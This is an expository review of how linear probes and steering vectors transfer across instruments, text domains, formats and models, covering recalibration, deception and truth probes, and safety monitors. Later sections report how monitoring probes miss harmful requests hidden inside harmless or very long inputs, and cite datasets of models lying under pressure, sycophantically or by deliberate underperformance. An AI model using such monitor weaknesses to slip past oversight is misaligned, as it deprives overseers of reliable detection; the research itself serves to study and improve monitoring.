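Chemists have long moved linear models from one instrument to another, a practice called calibration transfer. A near-infrared spectrometer measures how much light a sample absorbs at hundreds of wavelengths. A model then estimates, for example, the protein content of wheat as a weighted sum of these absorbances plus a constant, the same formula a linear probe uses. A second spectrometer with a slightly different lamp or detector records different absorbances for the same wheat, so the model's estimates are inaccurate.

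The simplest remedy is slope and bias correction. The laboratory measures a few samples of known protein content on the second instrument and fits a straight line from the model's estimates to the true values. If samples with 10%, 12% and 14% protein are estimated at 10.9%, 12.7% and 14.5%, subtracting 1.9 and dividing by 0.9 corrects all three. This correction fails if the error depends on something other than protein. If the second instrument's wavelength scale is slightly shifted, two samples with equal protein but different moisture may get different errors, and no line can correct both.

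The laboratory can instead map the spectra from one instrument to the other. In direct standardisation, it measures the same samples on both instruments and fits a matrix F that turns a spectrum x₂ from the second instrument into an estimate of the spectrum from the first. It doesn't need to know the samples' protein content to do this. The old model then runs on F·x₂ with its weights unchanged. Because w·(F·x₂) = (Fᵀw)·x₂, this is equivalent to using the direction Fᵀw on spectra from the second instrument. Piecewise direct standardisation needs fewer samples because it predicts each wavelength from only a few neighbouring ones.

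Slope and bias correction corresponds to Platt scaling, and a chat format that adds the same vector to every activation acts like an instrument with a constant bias. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* uses the same medical questions and answers in four writing styles, which could serve as the shared samples. With pairs like these, a team could fit a map from one style's activations to another's without knowing which answers are correct.

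The comparison with spectrometers has limits. A laboratory can measure the same jar of wheat on both machines, but two platforms rarely contain the same text in two versions. Activation coordinates also have no natural order like wavelengths, so a map can't be restricted to neighbouring coordinates, and a full map between activations of 4,096 numbers has almost 17 million entries. Protein content can be checked with a chemical reference method, while the reference for "deceptive" is the annotators' judgement. Finally, the probability that an ambiguous text is deceptive depends on how common deception is, whereas the protein content of one sample doesn't depend on the other samples. A probe can therefore need a new intercept even if its "instrument" hasn't changed.

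### Re-anchoring antibiotic-resistance models to a hospital

Three of the four studies below test predictors other than activation probes, but the corrections work on any predicted probability. Most of the studies measure calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins by probability, find the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin.

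The first of these studies, *ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026), predicts from health records whether an infection will resist an antibiotic. It uses boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, and 7.5 million test results from four American hospital systems. The researchers trained the model on three of the systems, recalibrated it on separate data from the same three, and applied it to the fourth. They then shifted the log-odds of every prediction to match the fourth system's resistance rate.

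The researchers tested 20 combinations of a model and a held-out hospital system. In the five where the resistance rates differed by at least three percentage points, the shift cut the average ECE from 0.061 to 0.037. The average over all 20 fell from 0.044 to 0.033, so in the other 15 it fell from about 0.038 to 0.032. The shift therefore corrected the part of the error that came from the base rate, bringing hospitals with unusual resistance rates roughly level with the rest, but an error of 0.03 to 0.04 remained in both groups. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the resistance rate in the test data, whereas a hospital would have to rely on last year's figures.

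They also resampled the test results to simulate larger differences in the resistance rate while keeping the scores within each class the same. When 40% of the infections were resistant, the shift lowered the median ECE from 0.20 to 0.06. This resampling guarantees label shift, so the remaining 0.06 must come mainly from probabilities that were already wrong at the new hospital.

An offset could not repair ranking. A model for vancomycin, trained at Stanford alone, had an AUROC of 0.84 there and 0.74 at another hospital system. Isotonic regression couldn't repair that either, but it helped other Stanford models whose probabilities were badly overconfident. It lowered their median Brier score from 0.227 to 0.115, and since an increasing curve adds no discrimination, this gain came from removing miscalibration. (The researchers chose between correction methods on the test data, so the 0.115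 is probably a little too low.)

### Typed decision models under simulated label shift

Typed decision models are language models that return a probability for each option the user lists, instead of writing an answer. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) tested three of these models, the language models behind two of them, and two trained classifiers in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*. They used five datasets and changed the class frequencies by resampling the test examples, so label shift held exactly, which is the best case for an offset. With more than two classes, each class gets its own offset.

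The table gives the ECE of the chosen option, averaged over 200 simulated shifts. Jev is a commercial typed decision model, Nimble-9B is an open one, and DeBERTa is a classifier that the researchers fine-tuned on each task. "Estimated" base rates come from the expectation-maximisation algorithm. The last two columns use labelled examples from before the shift (775 for financial sentiment, 1,921 for hate speech and 2,994 for user requests).

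| | No repair | Offset, estimated base rates | Offset, true base rates | Temperature scaling | Slope and intercepts, then offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, hate speech | 0.271 | 0.254 | 0.183 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
| Nimble-9B, hate speech | 0.325 | 0.306 | 0.213 | 0.110 | 0.069 |
| DeBERTa, hate speech | 0.140 | 0.116 | 0.097 | 0.066 | 0.037 |
| Jev, financial sentiment | 0.107 | 0.089 | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.038 |
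| Jev, user requests | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

On hate speech, an offset was not enough, even with the true base rates. Jev's ECE there was already 0.279 before any shift, so nearly all of the error was unrelated to the change in base rates. On user requests, Jev was well calibrated from the start and needed no repair. The most effective repair fitted a slope and intercepts to old labelled data, then applied an offset for the new base rates. With two classes, the first step is Platt scaling. This order suits a team that has labels from its old platform but none from the new one.

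The experiments also show that the "old" base rate in the formula should be the average of the model's own predictions on unshifted data. Iqbal and colleagues used this average because Jev had no training data for these tasks. For financial sentiment, it put 41% on "neutral", although 59.5% of the examples were neutral. Using the true frequencies instead raised the ECE under shift to 0.172, compared with 0.107 without any repair, because the algorithm treated Jev's bias against "neutral" as a change in class frequencies. A probe with an arbitrary intercept could run into the same problem.

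A single shift can make a confidence threshold much less reliable, even when shifts have little effect on average. The researchers set a confidence threshold that accepted 80% of the unshifted examples. Across the simulated shifts, Jev's error rate among accepted examples changed little on average, but one shift in the hate-speech data raised it by 22 percentage points.

The study also gives an idea of how many labels the last repair, learning the task anew, can require. DeBERTa needed between 100 and 250 labels to classify hate speech better than Jev. It needed between 2,500 and 5,000 for 64 kinds of requests to a home assistant, and for 150 kinds of user requests it was not clearly better even with 14,939. These figures are for fine-tuning a whole model, so a linear probe may need more or fewer labels.

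### Outcome predictors moved to a new agent

*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) examines a predictor that monitors an AI agent as it fixes software bugs and can stop the run early. The predictor consists of boosted trees that take as input the text of the agent's actions and the feedback on them. One part estimates the probability of success and another the probability of failure, and the run stops when either estimate reaches 0.95. Cao tested the predictor on each of ten agents in turn after training it on the other nine, using 4,989 runs on 500 tasks.

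Agents differ in how often they succeed, so Cao shifted the log-odds to match the new agent's true success rate. Before the shift, the average probability for predictions of failure exceeded the observed frequency by 0.106, and the shift reduced this gap to 0.042. The gap for predictions of success was already small and hardly changed, from 0.019 to 0.017. Cao had to exclude Gemini 3 Pro from the corrected comparison because all its test runs succeeded, and matching a 100% success rate would require an infinite shift.

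For some agents, the offset was clearly too small. When the predictor stopped GPT-5 mini runs and classed them as successes, its average probability was 0.97, but only 78% of those runs succeeded. The correction lowered the average to about 0.93. Closing the gap would require a shift of about −2.2 in log-odds, but the difference in base rates accounted for only −0.9. For Claude Opus 4.6, the gap for predictions of failure was 0.111 before the correction and 0.105 after it, though these figures come from only 41 stopped runs. Both errors persisted when Cao changed the training agents, the tasks and the stopping threshold.

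Fitting a new intercept to labelled GPT-5 mini runs could close the average gap, but Cao did not test recalibration. It would also be hard to tell a wrong intercept from a wrong slope with this data, because the predictor stops only at 0.95 or above and all the scores lie in a narrow range.

On a second benchmark, TerminalBench, the predictor never predicted success for GPT-5 mini. For Claude Opus 4.6, the corrected gap was 0.062, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.26, so the result neither confirms nor contradicts the first one. Among the 27 agents with enough predictions of failure, the median corrected gap was 0.01. The offset therefore left little error for most agents, but a team would need labelled runs to find the exceptions.

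### Medical probes across styles, specialties and exams

The medical study is the only one of the four that uses linear probes on activations. Its probes predict whether an answer to a medical question is correct. The researchers took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the American medical licensing exam, each with one right and one wrong answer. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite them in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, clinical notes and colloquial language. They trained logistic probes on four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using the textbook versions of 400 questions, and tested the probes on the other 100. The table shows averages over the four models.

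| Register | AUROC | ECE, no repair | ECE, Platt scaling | ECE, isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.775 | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.728 | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.631 | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Colloquial | 0.696 | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |

Half of the answers in each register are correct, so the base-rate offset is zero, but the scores still shifted between registers. For Llama-3-8B, the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patient language, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial language. Using these thresholds, which amounts to fitting an intercept for each register, raised this model's accuracy by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points over a threshold of 0.5. These gains are optimistic because the researchers chose each threshold on the test texts.

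Fitting only an intercept would not have corrected the probabilities, because the probes were overconfident even on textbook prose. On one statistics question, a probe gave the wrong answer a probability of 1.000 and the right answer 0.003. Platt scaling changed these to 0.795 and 0.249, which still ranks the wrong answer above the right one but shrinks the gap between them on the log-odds scale from more than 13 to 2.5. An intercept alone would not have changed that gap, because it shifts both log-odds by the same amount.

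The researchers fitted both curves on about 100 texts and suggest that isotonic regression did worse because it overfitted. Overfitting probably isn't the whole explanation, since the two methods did about equally well on textbook prose. It is unclear from the description whether the researchers refitted the curves for each register. If they fitted them on textbook prose alone, the large errors in the other registers would show that the curves do not transfer. The test sets are also small. With 100 texts spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of about 0.1, so the 0.086 for textbook prose after Platt scaling could be entirely noise.

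Retraining the probe on an equal mix of all four registers recovered some of the lost ranking performance. AUROC rose by an average of 0.06 on the three non-textbook registers and fell by at most 0.03 on textbook prose. These comparisons depend on the choice of layer. The table uses the best layer for each register, picked on the test texts, which gives an average AUROC loss of 0.095 outside textbook prose. A team with only textbook data would have to choose the layer using that data, and the loss is then 0.16.

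Moving to new medical specialties lowered AUROC by only 0.03. AUROC fell by 0.12 on medical questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and by 0.21, to 0.56, on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance-exam questions. The study reports calibration error only for the registers, but the AUROC limits how much recalibration could help. If the scores are bell-shaped and half the answers are correct, perfect recalibration gives a Brier score of about 0.19 at an AUROC of 0.775 and 0.247 at 0.56. Always predicting a probability of one half scores 0.25, so even a perfectly recalibrated probe would be almost useless on MedMCQA.

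To find out what was different about MedMCQA, the researchers tested rewritten versions of 100 of its questions. Rewriting the questions in MedQA's style, with the answers untouched, left the AUROC at 0.56. When Claude rewrote the answers as well, the AUROC rose to 0.73. This may be because Claude tended to make correct answers longer. A classifier that only counts words reaches an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten texts but 0.52 on the original MedMCQA questions. If the probes relied partly on length, that cue would be missing from the original questions, and retraining the probes on answers of equal length would be the remedy.

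## Probes moved to new domains within one model

A probe can fail on new texts even if the language model, the layer and the probe's weights stay the same. In a level failure, the new texts' scores are too high or too low but in the right order, so a new intercept or threshold fixes the probe. In a ranking failure, the order itself is wrong and the probe needs a new direction. In a failure of subtype mix, the probe handles each kind of positive example as well as before, but a kind it handles badly has become more common.

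### One truth direction or many

Researchers disagree about whether a language model has a single direction that separates truth from falsehood in every subject. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, argue that it doesn't. They had Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Another language model judged each answer right or wrong, and they trained a logistic probe to predict that judgment from the activation at the end of the answer.

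Probes for three datasets of factual questions worked on one another's datasets, but those for biology and mathematics mostly did not transfer. The cosine of the angle between two probes' weight vectors (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) was usually below 0.5. Pairs with a higher cosine tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59.

Training on a mixture of datasets didn't help with an unseen task. A probe trained on six datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself, and no weighted sum of probes trained separately on the first six could match the probe trained on the seventh.

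In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that general and domain-specific truth directions coexist. They gave Llama-3.3-70B ready-made statements of five types: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the type it was trained on and transferred well to the other four. The definitional probe, for example, reached 0.99 on empirical statements.

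The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two unusual kinds of lie. To collect sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked again after a user with impressive credentials had stated an answer. If the model dropped its original answer to agree with the user, they counted the new answer as a lie. For "expectation-inverted" lies, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then violated the instruction, so they counted it as a lie.

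These are ranking failures, since the AUROC fell from above 0.95 to near chance. Yet a probe trained on all the domains together did about as well in each domain as the best single-domain probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists, even though training on one domain doesn't find it.

The two sets of results are compatible. Suppose truth raises only the first coordinate of the activation in one domain and only the second in another, each time by four standard deviations. A probe that uses only the first coordinate has an AUROC of 0.998 in the first domain and 0.5 in the second. A probe that adds the two coordinates reaches 0.98 in both. Its direction is general in that it works in both domains, but the model has no shared representation of truth.

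Azizian and colleagues similarly found that training one probe on all seven datasets worked about as well as adding up the seven separate weight vectors, and that both performed nearly as well as the specialised probes. Ying and colleagues also suggest that their general direction may be a sum of specific ones. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along the general direction made the model slightly worse at telling right answers to factual questions from wrong ones, while steering along most of the specific directions made it slightly better.

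There is better evidence that domain-specific directions exist. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this until little shared information was left. New probes still distinguished truth from falsehood in the domain they were trained on, but were near chance in the others.

The two teams also mean different things by truth. Azizian and colleagues label the model's own answers, and a model often answers wrongly because it doesn't know. Their probes may therefore detect signs of difficulty, which could look different in arithmetic and biology. Ying and colleagues' five types are statements written by someone else, so the model's knowledge doesn't affect the label. This difference in labels could explain some of the disagreement about transfer.

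A team that can include its target domain in the training data can expect one linear probe to work reasonably well across all its domains. Neither study gives reason to expect this for a domain missing from the training data, and Ying and colleagues warn that even broadly trained probes may miss new types of deception.

The model's own training also affects transfer. Ying and colleagues trained probes on ordinary statements and tested them on sycophantic lies. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. In two Qwen models, this gap appeared only with a heavier penalty on the probe's weights, so the gap depends partly on how the probe is fitted.

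### Rankings that reverse

An AUROC below 0.5 means a probe tends to rank positives below negatives. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary types of statement. Reversing the sign of its scores would raise the AUROC to about 0.72.

The labels probably explain much of this reversal, because the "lies" in the training data were true statements. Whether the meaning of "lie" differs between the datasets depends on the definition. If a lie is a false statement, the two datasets are labeled in opposite ways, but if a lie is a statement that goes against what the user asked for, one rule covers nearly all the data, since most of the ordinary statements answer a request for a fact. The jointly trained probe did well on both datasets, which a probe for literal truth alone could not do.

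*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found a more extreme reversal in a case where "true" clearly kept the same meaning. A probe for Llama-3.1-8B was trained on affirmative statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and tested on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10, it was almost perfect on the affirmative statements but had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated ones.

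A probe would behave this way if it detected whether the city and the country belong together, which they do in a true affirmative statement but not in a true negated one. Around layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and a direction that ignores negation explained about 10%. The two directions explained equal shares at layer 12, and the second dominated in the middle layers, where the probe also worked on negated statements. A team that tested only affirmative statements would have no reason to avoid the early layers.

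A change in base rate can't produce such reversals, because it doesn't affect a frozen probe's AUROC. Chance is also unlikely to explain the AUROC of 0.28, because the standard error is about 0.015 with 600 true and 600 false statements.

Platt scaling normally preserves the order in which a probe ranks examples, but it reverses that order if the fitted slope is negative. A team that finds a negative slope should look for the cause before using the corrected probabilities. In the negation example, the reversed probe would work on negated statements and fail on affirmative ones.

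### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

The ordinary cosine treats all coordinates alike, although a weight has little effect on the scores if its coordinate barely varies. Mahalanobis cosine similarity takes this into account:

MCS(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the new texts' activations, with both classes pooled. The numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores on those texts, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations, so the measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores.

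Suppose the activation has two independent coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, and the probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which suggests that the probes are nearly opposite. The Mahalanobis version is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, because both probes' scores depend mainly on the first coordinate.

Ying and colleagues compared each probe with a reference probe trained on labelled texts from the new domain. In their main test, on ten truthfulness datasets, a linear fit on Mahalanobis similarity explained 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), while ordinary cosine similarity explained 44% (56% in the first paper). On eight general text-classification datasets, Mahalanobis similarity explained 94% and cosine similarity 6%.

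They explain the straight line with the standard formula for normally distributed scores, AUROC = Φ(s/√2), where s is the gap between the two classes' average scores divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the classes are equally common and the reference probe separates them almost perfectly, the Mahalanobis similarity is close to s/√(4 + s²). AUROC and the similarity flatten at similar values of s, so plotting one against the other gives a nearly straight line with a slope of about 0.56.

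| s | Mahalanobis similarity | AUROC | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.82 | −0.38 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The expression s/√(4 + s²) is also the correlation between a probe's scores and the true labels. This makes the R² of 0.98 less surprising, because the scores of a near-perfect reference probe are almost the same as the labels. The measure then reflects how well the old probe's scores follow the labels in the new domain. Computing it requires labelled texts from that domain, which a team could also use to compute the AUROC directly. The result is most useful as a warning that two weight vectors can be nearly orthogonal by the ordinary cosine and still belong to probes that rank texts similarly.

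Class imbalance weakens the relationship between Mahalanobis similarity and AUROC. If π is the base rate, the 4 in the formula becomes 1/[π(1−π)]. A probe with an AUROC of 0.76 has a Mahalanobis similarity of 0.45 when half the texts are positive but only 0.14 when 2% are, although it ranks texts equally well. In synthetic data with base rates from 50% to 0.4%, R² fell to 0.84. Comparing similarities across domains with different base rates can therefore mislead, unless Σ gives both classes equal weight.

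Difference-of-means probes also weaken it, lowering R² to 0.79 on the real activations. The scores of such a reference probe vary a lot in ways unrelated to the label.

### Probes for separate types of deception

Natarajan and colleagues trained their deception probes on pairs of examples in which the model states the same fact after an honest or a dishonest instruction. The baseline instruction is to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. The sixteen specialised probes use instructions for concealment, lying under pressure and other kinds of deception. Across 2,000 probes with different settings, the choice of instruction accounted for 71% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts for 2.5%.

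The table gives AUROCs on some of the ten test datasets, with the best specialised probe for each.

| Test dataset | Baseline | Best specialised probe |
|---|---|---|
| Model lies under pressure about facts it knows | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Model deliberately underperforms on a test | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Model produces disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Model follows an explicit instruction to lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
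| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The second column of results is biased upward because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each dataset using results on that same dataset. When they chose a single probe using separate validation examples, the average was 0.721. They also generated 16 new datasets, one for each type of deception. The matching probe beat the baseline on 12 of them but was among the three best on only eight.

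The baseline probe also reverses the ranking on lies under pressure, where it scores 0.374. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation. A customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two 737 MAX crashes, and the probe flags the model's truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that this probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lies learned a similar association directly from its labels.

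Each low AUROC in the table means the probe ranked examples poorly. In nine of the ten cases, probes trained on part of a test dataset reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on the rest, so the activations in those cases contained enough information for a linear probe to rank the examples well, though these probes could also have used cues peculiar to their dataset. The table doesn't show whether a threshold set on one dataset would work on another.

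When a probe ranks one type of deception poorly, its overall AUROC depends on how common that type is. If every type is compared with the same honest texts, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each type, weighted by the type's share of the deceptive texts. If the baseline kept its AUROCs of 0.984 on instructed lies and 0.374 on lies under pressure, its overall AUROC would be 0.92 with nine instructed lies for every lie under pressure, and 0.44 with the proportions reversed. The probe, the honest texts and the total share of deception would not have changed.

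### Probes for high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find conversations in which the model's output could cause serious harm. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training texts in pairs, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. The six test sets were much less artificial and included medical notes, mental-health posts and requests from people trying to elicit harmful answers.

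The main probe for Llama-3.3-70B reached an average AUROC of 0.916 without any training on these sources. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes texts, compared with 55% for the best prompted or fine-tuned language model. If 1% of conversations were high-stakes, about 70% of that probe's alarms would be false. Performance on real traffic might be worse, because McKenzie and colleagues removed texts that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous.

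The probes mostly underestimated the stakes. Half the texts in each test set are high-stakes, and the paired training texts should have a similar base rate. A correction for base rates would therefore be close to zero, so this level failure has another cause. On the mental-health posts, the probes were especially poorly calibrated and also ranked texts less well than most of the language models, so recalibration alone would not be enough.

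Labelled texts from the target source repaired some of the loss in ranking. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report in their summary that 32 such texts raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97. Without the earlier training, a new direction would need far more texts.

The probe also made individual mistakes. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, and deleting the word "emergency" changed the classification. Jokes about serious subjects lowered its scores, as did reassuring words in phrases like "responsible money laundering". Hiding a request for ways to harass people inside a request for a Barcelona itinerary also lowered the score.

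A single mistake doesn't show how a probe would fail in a new domain. If the word "emergency" adds a fixed amount to the probe's score and every text from a hospital's emergency department contains it, all the scores rise equally, which is a level failure. If only half the texts contain it, some harmless texts will score higher than serious ones, which is a ranking failure.

McKenzie and colleagues worked around the poor calibration when they combined probes with language models. They sent the texts closest to the median score to the language model to be checked, instead of those closest to a probability of 0.5. A constant error in the scores doesn't change which texts are closest to the median, but this rule finds the uncertain texts only if about half of all texts are high-stakes. If 1% were, the text in the middle of the ranking would almost certainly be low-stakes. McKenzie and colleagues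 don't recommend this rule for real deployments.

### Long inputs to Gemini

The Barcelona example has a harmful request hidden in a harmless one. Kramár and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale by placing requests for help with cyberattacks before, after or inside large amounts of code. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The validation data used to set the thresholds contained no long inputs.

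| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averages all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention within short windows, uses the highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Uses the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

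Averaging over tokens dilutes the attack. If the request takes up 500 of 900,000 tokens, it contributes less than 0.1% of the average, and almost all of the score comes from ordinary code. An attention probe learns to give relevant tokens more weight, but hundreds of thousands of tokens with small weights can still outweigh a few hundred important ones.

Taking the maximum score has the opposite problem, because longer inputs are more likely to contain a harmless token that scores high. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of a high score. The chance of at least one high score is then 0.1% in an input of 1,000 tokens and 59% in an input of 900,000. Taking the highest average over windows of ten tokens reduces both problems, since a window is too short to dilute an attack and a single stray token has less influence.

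Label shift can't explain these errors, because it doesn't change the share of attacks that a probe misses. But the error rates don't show whether the failures are in level or ranking. The linear probe caught 0.9% of long attacks and flagged 0.5% of harmless long inputs, which is compatible with any AUROC from about 0.01 to 0.99. A separate threshold for long inputs would fix the probe if its AUROC is near the top of that range, but no threshold would if it is near 0.5. For the probe that flagged 82.1% of harmless inputs, the AUROC could be anything from 0.18 to 1.

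The probe in the third row of the table makes so few errors of either kind that its AUROC on long inputs must be at least 0.97, so the activations contain enough information for a probe to rank long inputs well. But training on long inputs cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so Kramár and colleagues looked for ways of combining tokens that work without training on long inputs.

### A perfect AUROC and no alarms

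A high AUROC is useful only if the positive examples are the cases the probe is meant to detect. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi looked for signals that a model was about to do something harmful. One candidate was a direction that separated a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the original model with an AUROC of 1.000.

They then audited 143 contexts at the point just before the model's turn, and the direction crossed its threshold in none of them. It also stayed below the threshold in all 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe text that had been started for it.

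The AUROC of 1.000 measures how well the direction identifies which model produced an activation, while an alarm has to detect whether the model is about to cause harm. A lower threshold would produce some alarms, but the counts don't show whether harmful cases would score higher than harmless ones. The alarm could therefore have failed because the scores were too low overall, because they ranked cases poorly, or both. The perfect AUROC is no evidence that the direction would work as an alarm after recalibration.

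A second test by Fomin and colleagues shows how a probe can depend on the subject of a text. Features from Llama-3.1-8B identified a prompt's domain almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's future behaviour reached an AUROC of 0.801, but its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. In five of six pairings, probes trained on one domain gave no improvement in another.

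Differences in base rate between domains can produce an AUROC like 0.801 by themselves. Suppose two domains are equally common, and the model behaves unsafely in 80% of cases in one and 20% in the other. A probe that detects only the domain has an AUROC of 0.80 on the combined data and 0.50 within each domain. The combined score can make the probe appear to detect unsafe behaviour, but reporting AUROC separately for each domain would show that it doesn't.

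### Concept vectors across question formats

Steering uses only the direction, so correcting for the base rate can't help if a steering vector stops working in a new format. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested two kinds of vector in four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The tests used seven relations between words, such as antonym, synonym and singular–plural, and presented each as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English.

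Both kinds of vector are sums of the outputs of a few attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. For a "function vector", Opiełka and colleagues chose the heads whose outputs most increased the probability of the right answer when copied into a scrambled prompt. For a "concept vector", a term they use more narrowly than usual, they chose heads whose outputs were similar for prompts with the same relation, whatever the format. The two methods picked almost entirely different heads, and in each model their top five had none in common.

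Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. In Llama-3.1-70B, function vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine of 0.90 across different relations, so the format mattered more than the relation. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation but kept some trace of the format, with an average cosine of 0.55 within a question type.

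These are ordinary cosines, which can mislead, but steering gave similar results. In one test, the prompt mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French and ended with the word "salty". Without steering, Llama-3.1-70B gave "sweet" a probability of 2% and favoured a French translation. For each format, the table shows the token whose probability rose most after Opiełka and colleagues added the antonym vector taken from that format.

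| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | "su", the start of a French word, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice, English | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vectors carried the language or layout of their source prompts into the answer. Across all the relations, they had the larger effect when the formats matched, while the concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects when the formats differed. A vector that steers well in one format may therefore be a poor choice for another, and testing vectors only in their original format would favour function vectors, which are less stable.

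## Carrying probes and concept vectors from one model to another

A company that replaces its language model can't directly reuse its deception probe, because the probe's weights refer to the old model's coordinates. Llama-3.1-8B activations have 4,096 numbers and Qwen2.5-14B activations have 5,120, so a Llama probe has too few weights for a Qwen activation. Even if two unrelated models have activations of the same length, the 17th number in one has no particular connection to the 17th number in the other.

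Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, show why the coordinates are arbitrary. A model multiplies its final activation h by a matrix Λ to get a score for every possible next token. If we replace h with Ah, where A is any invertible matrix, and Λ with ΛA⁻¹, the product is still Λh. The outputs stay the same, but a probe trained on h no longer works. Conversely, Lee and Kondor prove that if two models give the same output scores for every input, then under mild conditions their final activations differ only by an affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant vector. The proof doesn't cover real models from different families, which give different outputs, or the middle layers that researchers usually probe. How well an affine map connects two real models therefore has to be tested.

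### Two transfer rules

To find such a map, researchers run the same texts through models A and B and record both activations. Sadeghi and Becker did this with 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia: 6,400 full sentences and the first halves of the same sentences. Using ridge regression, which penalises large entries, they fitted a matrix M and an offset m so that

h_B ≈ M·h_A + m.

They fitted the reverse map, h_A ≈ N·h_B + n, separately, so N is not the inverse of M. M has no inverse if the two models' activations have different numbers of dimensions. The texts had no concept labels, so the fit could not favour directions that separate, say, true from false statements.

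A steering vector δ is a displacement. If A's activation moves from h_A to h_A + δ, the mapped activation in B moves by

M·(h_A + δ) + m − (M·h_A + m) = M·δ.

A steering vector therefore goes forward through the map. A probe, by contrast, turns an activation into a score. To compute that score from B's activation, we first translate the activation back into A's coordinates:

w_A·h_A + b_A ≈ w_A·(N·h_B + n) + b_A = (Nᵀw_A)·h_B + (w_A·n + b_A).

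The direction of the transferred probe is thus Nᵀw_A, the transpose of the reverse map applied to the old direction.

Suppose each activation has two coordinates. B's first coordinate is ten times A's plus 5, and the second is the same in both models. In A, the probe's weights and the steering vector are both (1, 1), and the probe has no intercept. In B, the probe's weights become (0.1, 1) with an intercept of −0.5, and the steering vector becomes (10, 1). The weights and the steering vector are now 79° apart, but adding the steering vector still raises the probe's score by 2, as it did in A. If a team converted the probe's weights as though they were a steering vector, they would get (10, 1), and the score would depend almost entirely on the first coordinate.

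The two rules give the same vector if the map is an orthogonal Procrustes map, which can rotate and reflect activations but not stretch them. Such a map could not reproduce the tenfold stretch in the example.

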